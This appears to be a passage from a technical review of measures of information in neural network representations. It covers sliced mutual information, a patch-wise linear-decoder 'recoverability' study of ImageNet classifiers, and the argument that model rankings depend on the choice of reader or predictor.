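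Sliced mutual information also gives higher values to representations that repeat information. Semenenko and colleagues sent five nearly identical numbers through a noisy channel after one of two rescalings, and true and sliced information ranked the rescalings in opposite orders. Whitening, which made the numbers uncorrelated, gave 7.48 nats of true information and 0.17 nats of sliced information. Standardisation, which left them nearly identical, gave 3.04 nats of true information and 1.82 nats of sliced information.

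Sliced mutual information also doesn't vary between models if a researcher treats the dataset as the whole population. Projecting N different activation vectors onto almost any direction gives N different numbers, so the sliced information about the input is again log N. In the parity example, the sliced information about the label is 1 bit for both models. The measure is only informative if the researcher models the data as continuous or adds noise.

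### How much of a layer's input a decoder can rebuild

The study by Spiridonov and colleagues uses no labels and asks how much of a layer's own input a decoder can reconstruct from its output. They examined nine image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, among them VGG16, ResNet50 and AlexNet. A convolutional layer processes an image in small patches, so they worked patch by patch:

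1. Sample one input patch per image at every layer, 40,000 for training and 8,000 for testing.
2. Pass each patch through the layer's weights, normalisation and activation function.
3. Fit a linear decoder that rebuilds the patch from the output. Least squares gives the best one directly, with no random training.
4. Report R² on the test patches, which they call recoverability.

In seven of the nine networks, recoverability across layers with filters larger than one pixel began near 1.0 and ended between 0.1 and 0.4. In MobileNetV2 it fell only to 0.66, and in EfficientNet-B0 it rose from 0.49 to 0.79 at the last layer.

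Spiridonov and colleagues counted the principal components, or main directions of variation, needed to cover 98% of the variance in a layer's input patches, then divided by the number of output channels. This ratio explained recoverability better than depth did. Layers with higher ratios tended to have lower recoverability, with rank correlations from −0.55 to −0.91 across networks. Four layers of ResNet50 with identical shapes had ratios of 6.9, 3.5, 6.8 and 7.6, and their recoverabilities were 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38, respectively.

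To separate the effect of training from that of architecture, the paper repeats the measurements with random weights in each layer. Averaged over layers, trained weights preserved less of the input than random ones in 10 of 13 networks (the nine plus four trained on smaller images). The differences, trained minus random, ranged from −0.103 in AlexNet to +0.039 in a small-image ResNet18. Three of the ten negative differences are smaller than 0.01 in magnitude, which the paper treats as within the decoder's margin of error.

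They also tested the effect of decoder size, using decoders with a hidden layer 1, 4 or 16 times the layer's width. They had decided in advance that the result should stop improving as the decoder grew in at least 80% of cases, but it did so in only 63%. Recoverability is therefore a lower bound on what a stronger decoder could rebuild. The comparison between trained and random weights was more stable, with the same sign for the linear decoder and the largest one in 18 of 20 cases.

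Recoverability (R²) and mutual information can still disagree when both are known exactly. Spiridonov and colleagues modelled the input patches of four ResNet18 layers as normal distributions and added noise to the output to make the mutual information finite. The two measures ranked trained and random filters in opposite orders in 6 of 16 comparisons. R² gives most weight to the directions in which the input varies most, while mutual information counts every direction that is still detectable despite the noise. Suppose an input has two independent parts with variances 99 and 1. One layer passes on only the first part and another only the second, at the same output strength and with the same small noise. Their mutual information with the input is equal, but their recoverabilities are about 0.99 and 0.01.

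### Who chooses the reader

The main objection to all of these measures is that the ranking of models can depend on the choice of reader, so a researcher could look for a reader that ranks their favourite model first. In the parity table, model B ranks first with a linear reader, model A ranks first with a reader that compares the two stored bits, and the models tie with a small network.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image models by how well one layer's activations predict the other's. Measured similarity also depended on the predictor here. It was lowest when the predictor could only rotate the activations, higher when it could also rescale them, and highest when it could apply any linear map. Almudévar and Ortega call the choice of predictor a "crucial design freedom" because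 it lets researchers define similarity for their application.

Their defence is stronger because measures without a stated reader often have an implicit one. Among fully connected networks, they found that two popular similarity scores, CKA and RSA, closely tracked their own measure with rotation and rescaling (R² of 0.94 and 0.91). A bin width implies a reader that cannot tell apart two activations in the same bin. A noise level also implies a reader, though Goldfeld and colleagues declared their noise level as part of the network.

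The declared reader can also be chosen to match how the representation will be used. If an engineer plans to put a linear classifier on top of frozen activations, the linear score is the relevant one, even if a larger network could do better. If a company wants to know whether stored activations expose its users' text, it should assume the strongest reader available, and the recovery algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues suggests that they do expose it. These two measures could rank the same models differently, and both rankings could be correct for their purposes.

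It is less clear which reader fits when the question is what the rest of the network can use. Researchers often use linear probes as a stand-in for the next layer. *Use and usability* (2026), a survey of how several fields use the word "representation", notes that for nervous systems a linear probe may be too strict, since single neurons can compute nonlinear functions, or too loose, since real connections are sparse and can't reach every combination of units.

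A comparison can be unfair even when the reader is stated. The framework's key strength, according to *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), is that it puts many comparisons on a common scale of bits, but two models share that scale only if they face the same family of readers. A linear reader has five times as many weights to fit on a layer of 5,120 units as on one of 1,024, so the wider model gets a more flexible reader even though both readers are linear. Running an untrained copy of each model through the same procedure would show how much of a gap comes from width.

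Usable information also measures what the best reader in the family can extract, and a system may not use that reader. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) describes two systems that both have one bit of usable information about the correct answer. One always answers correctly, and the other is wrong half the time because its predictor doesn't use information that a better one in the same family could.
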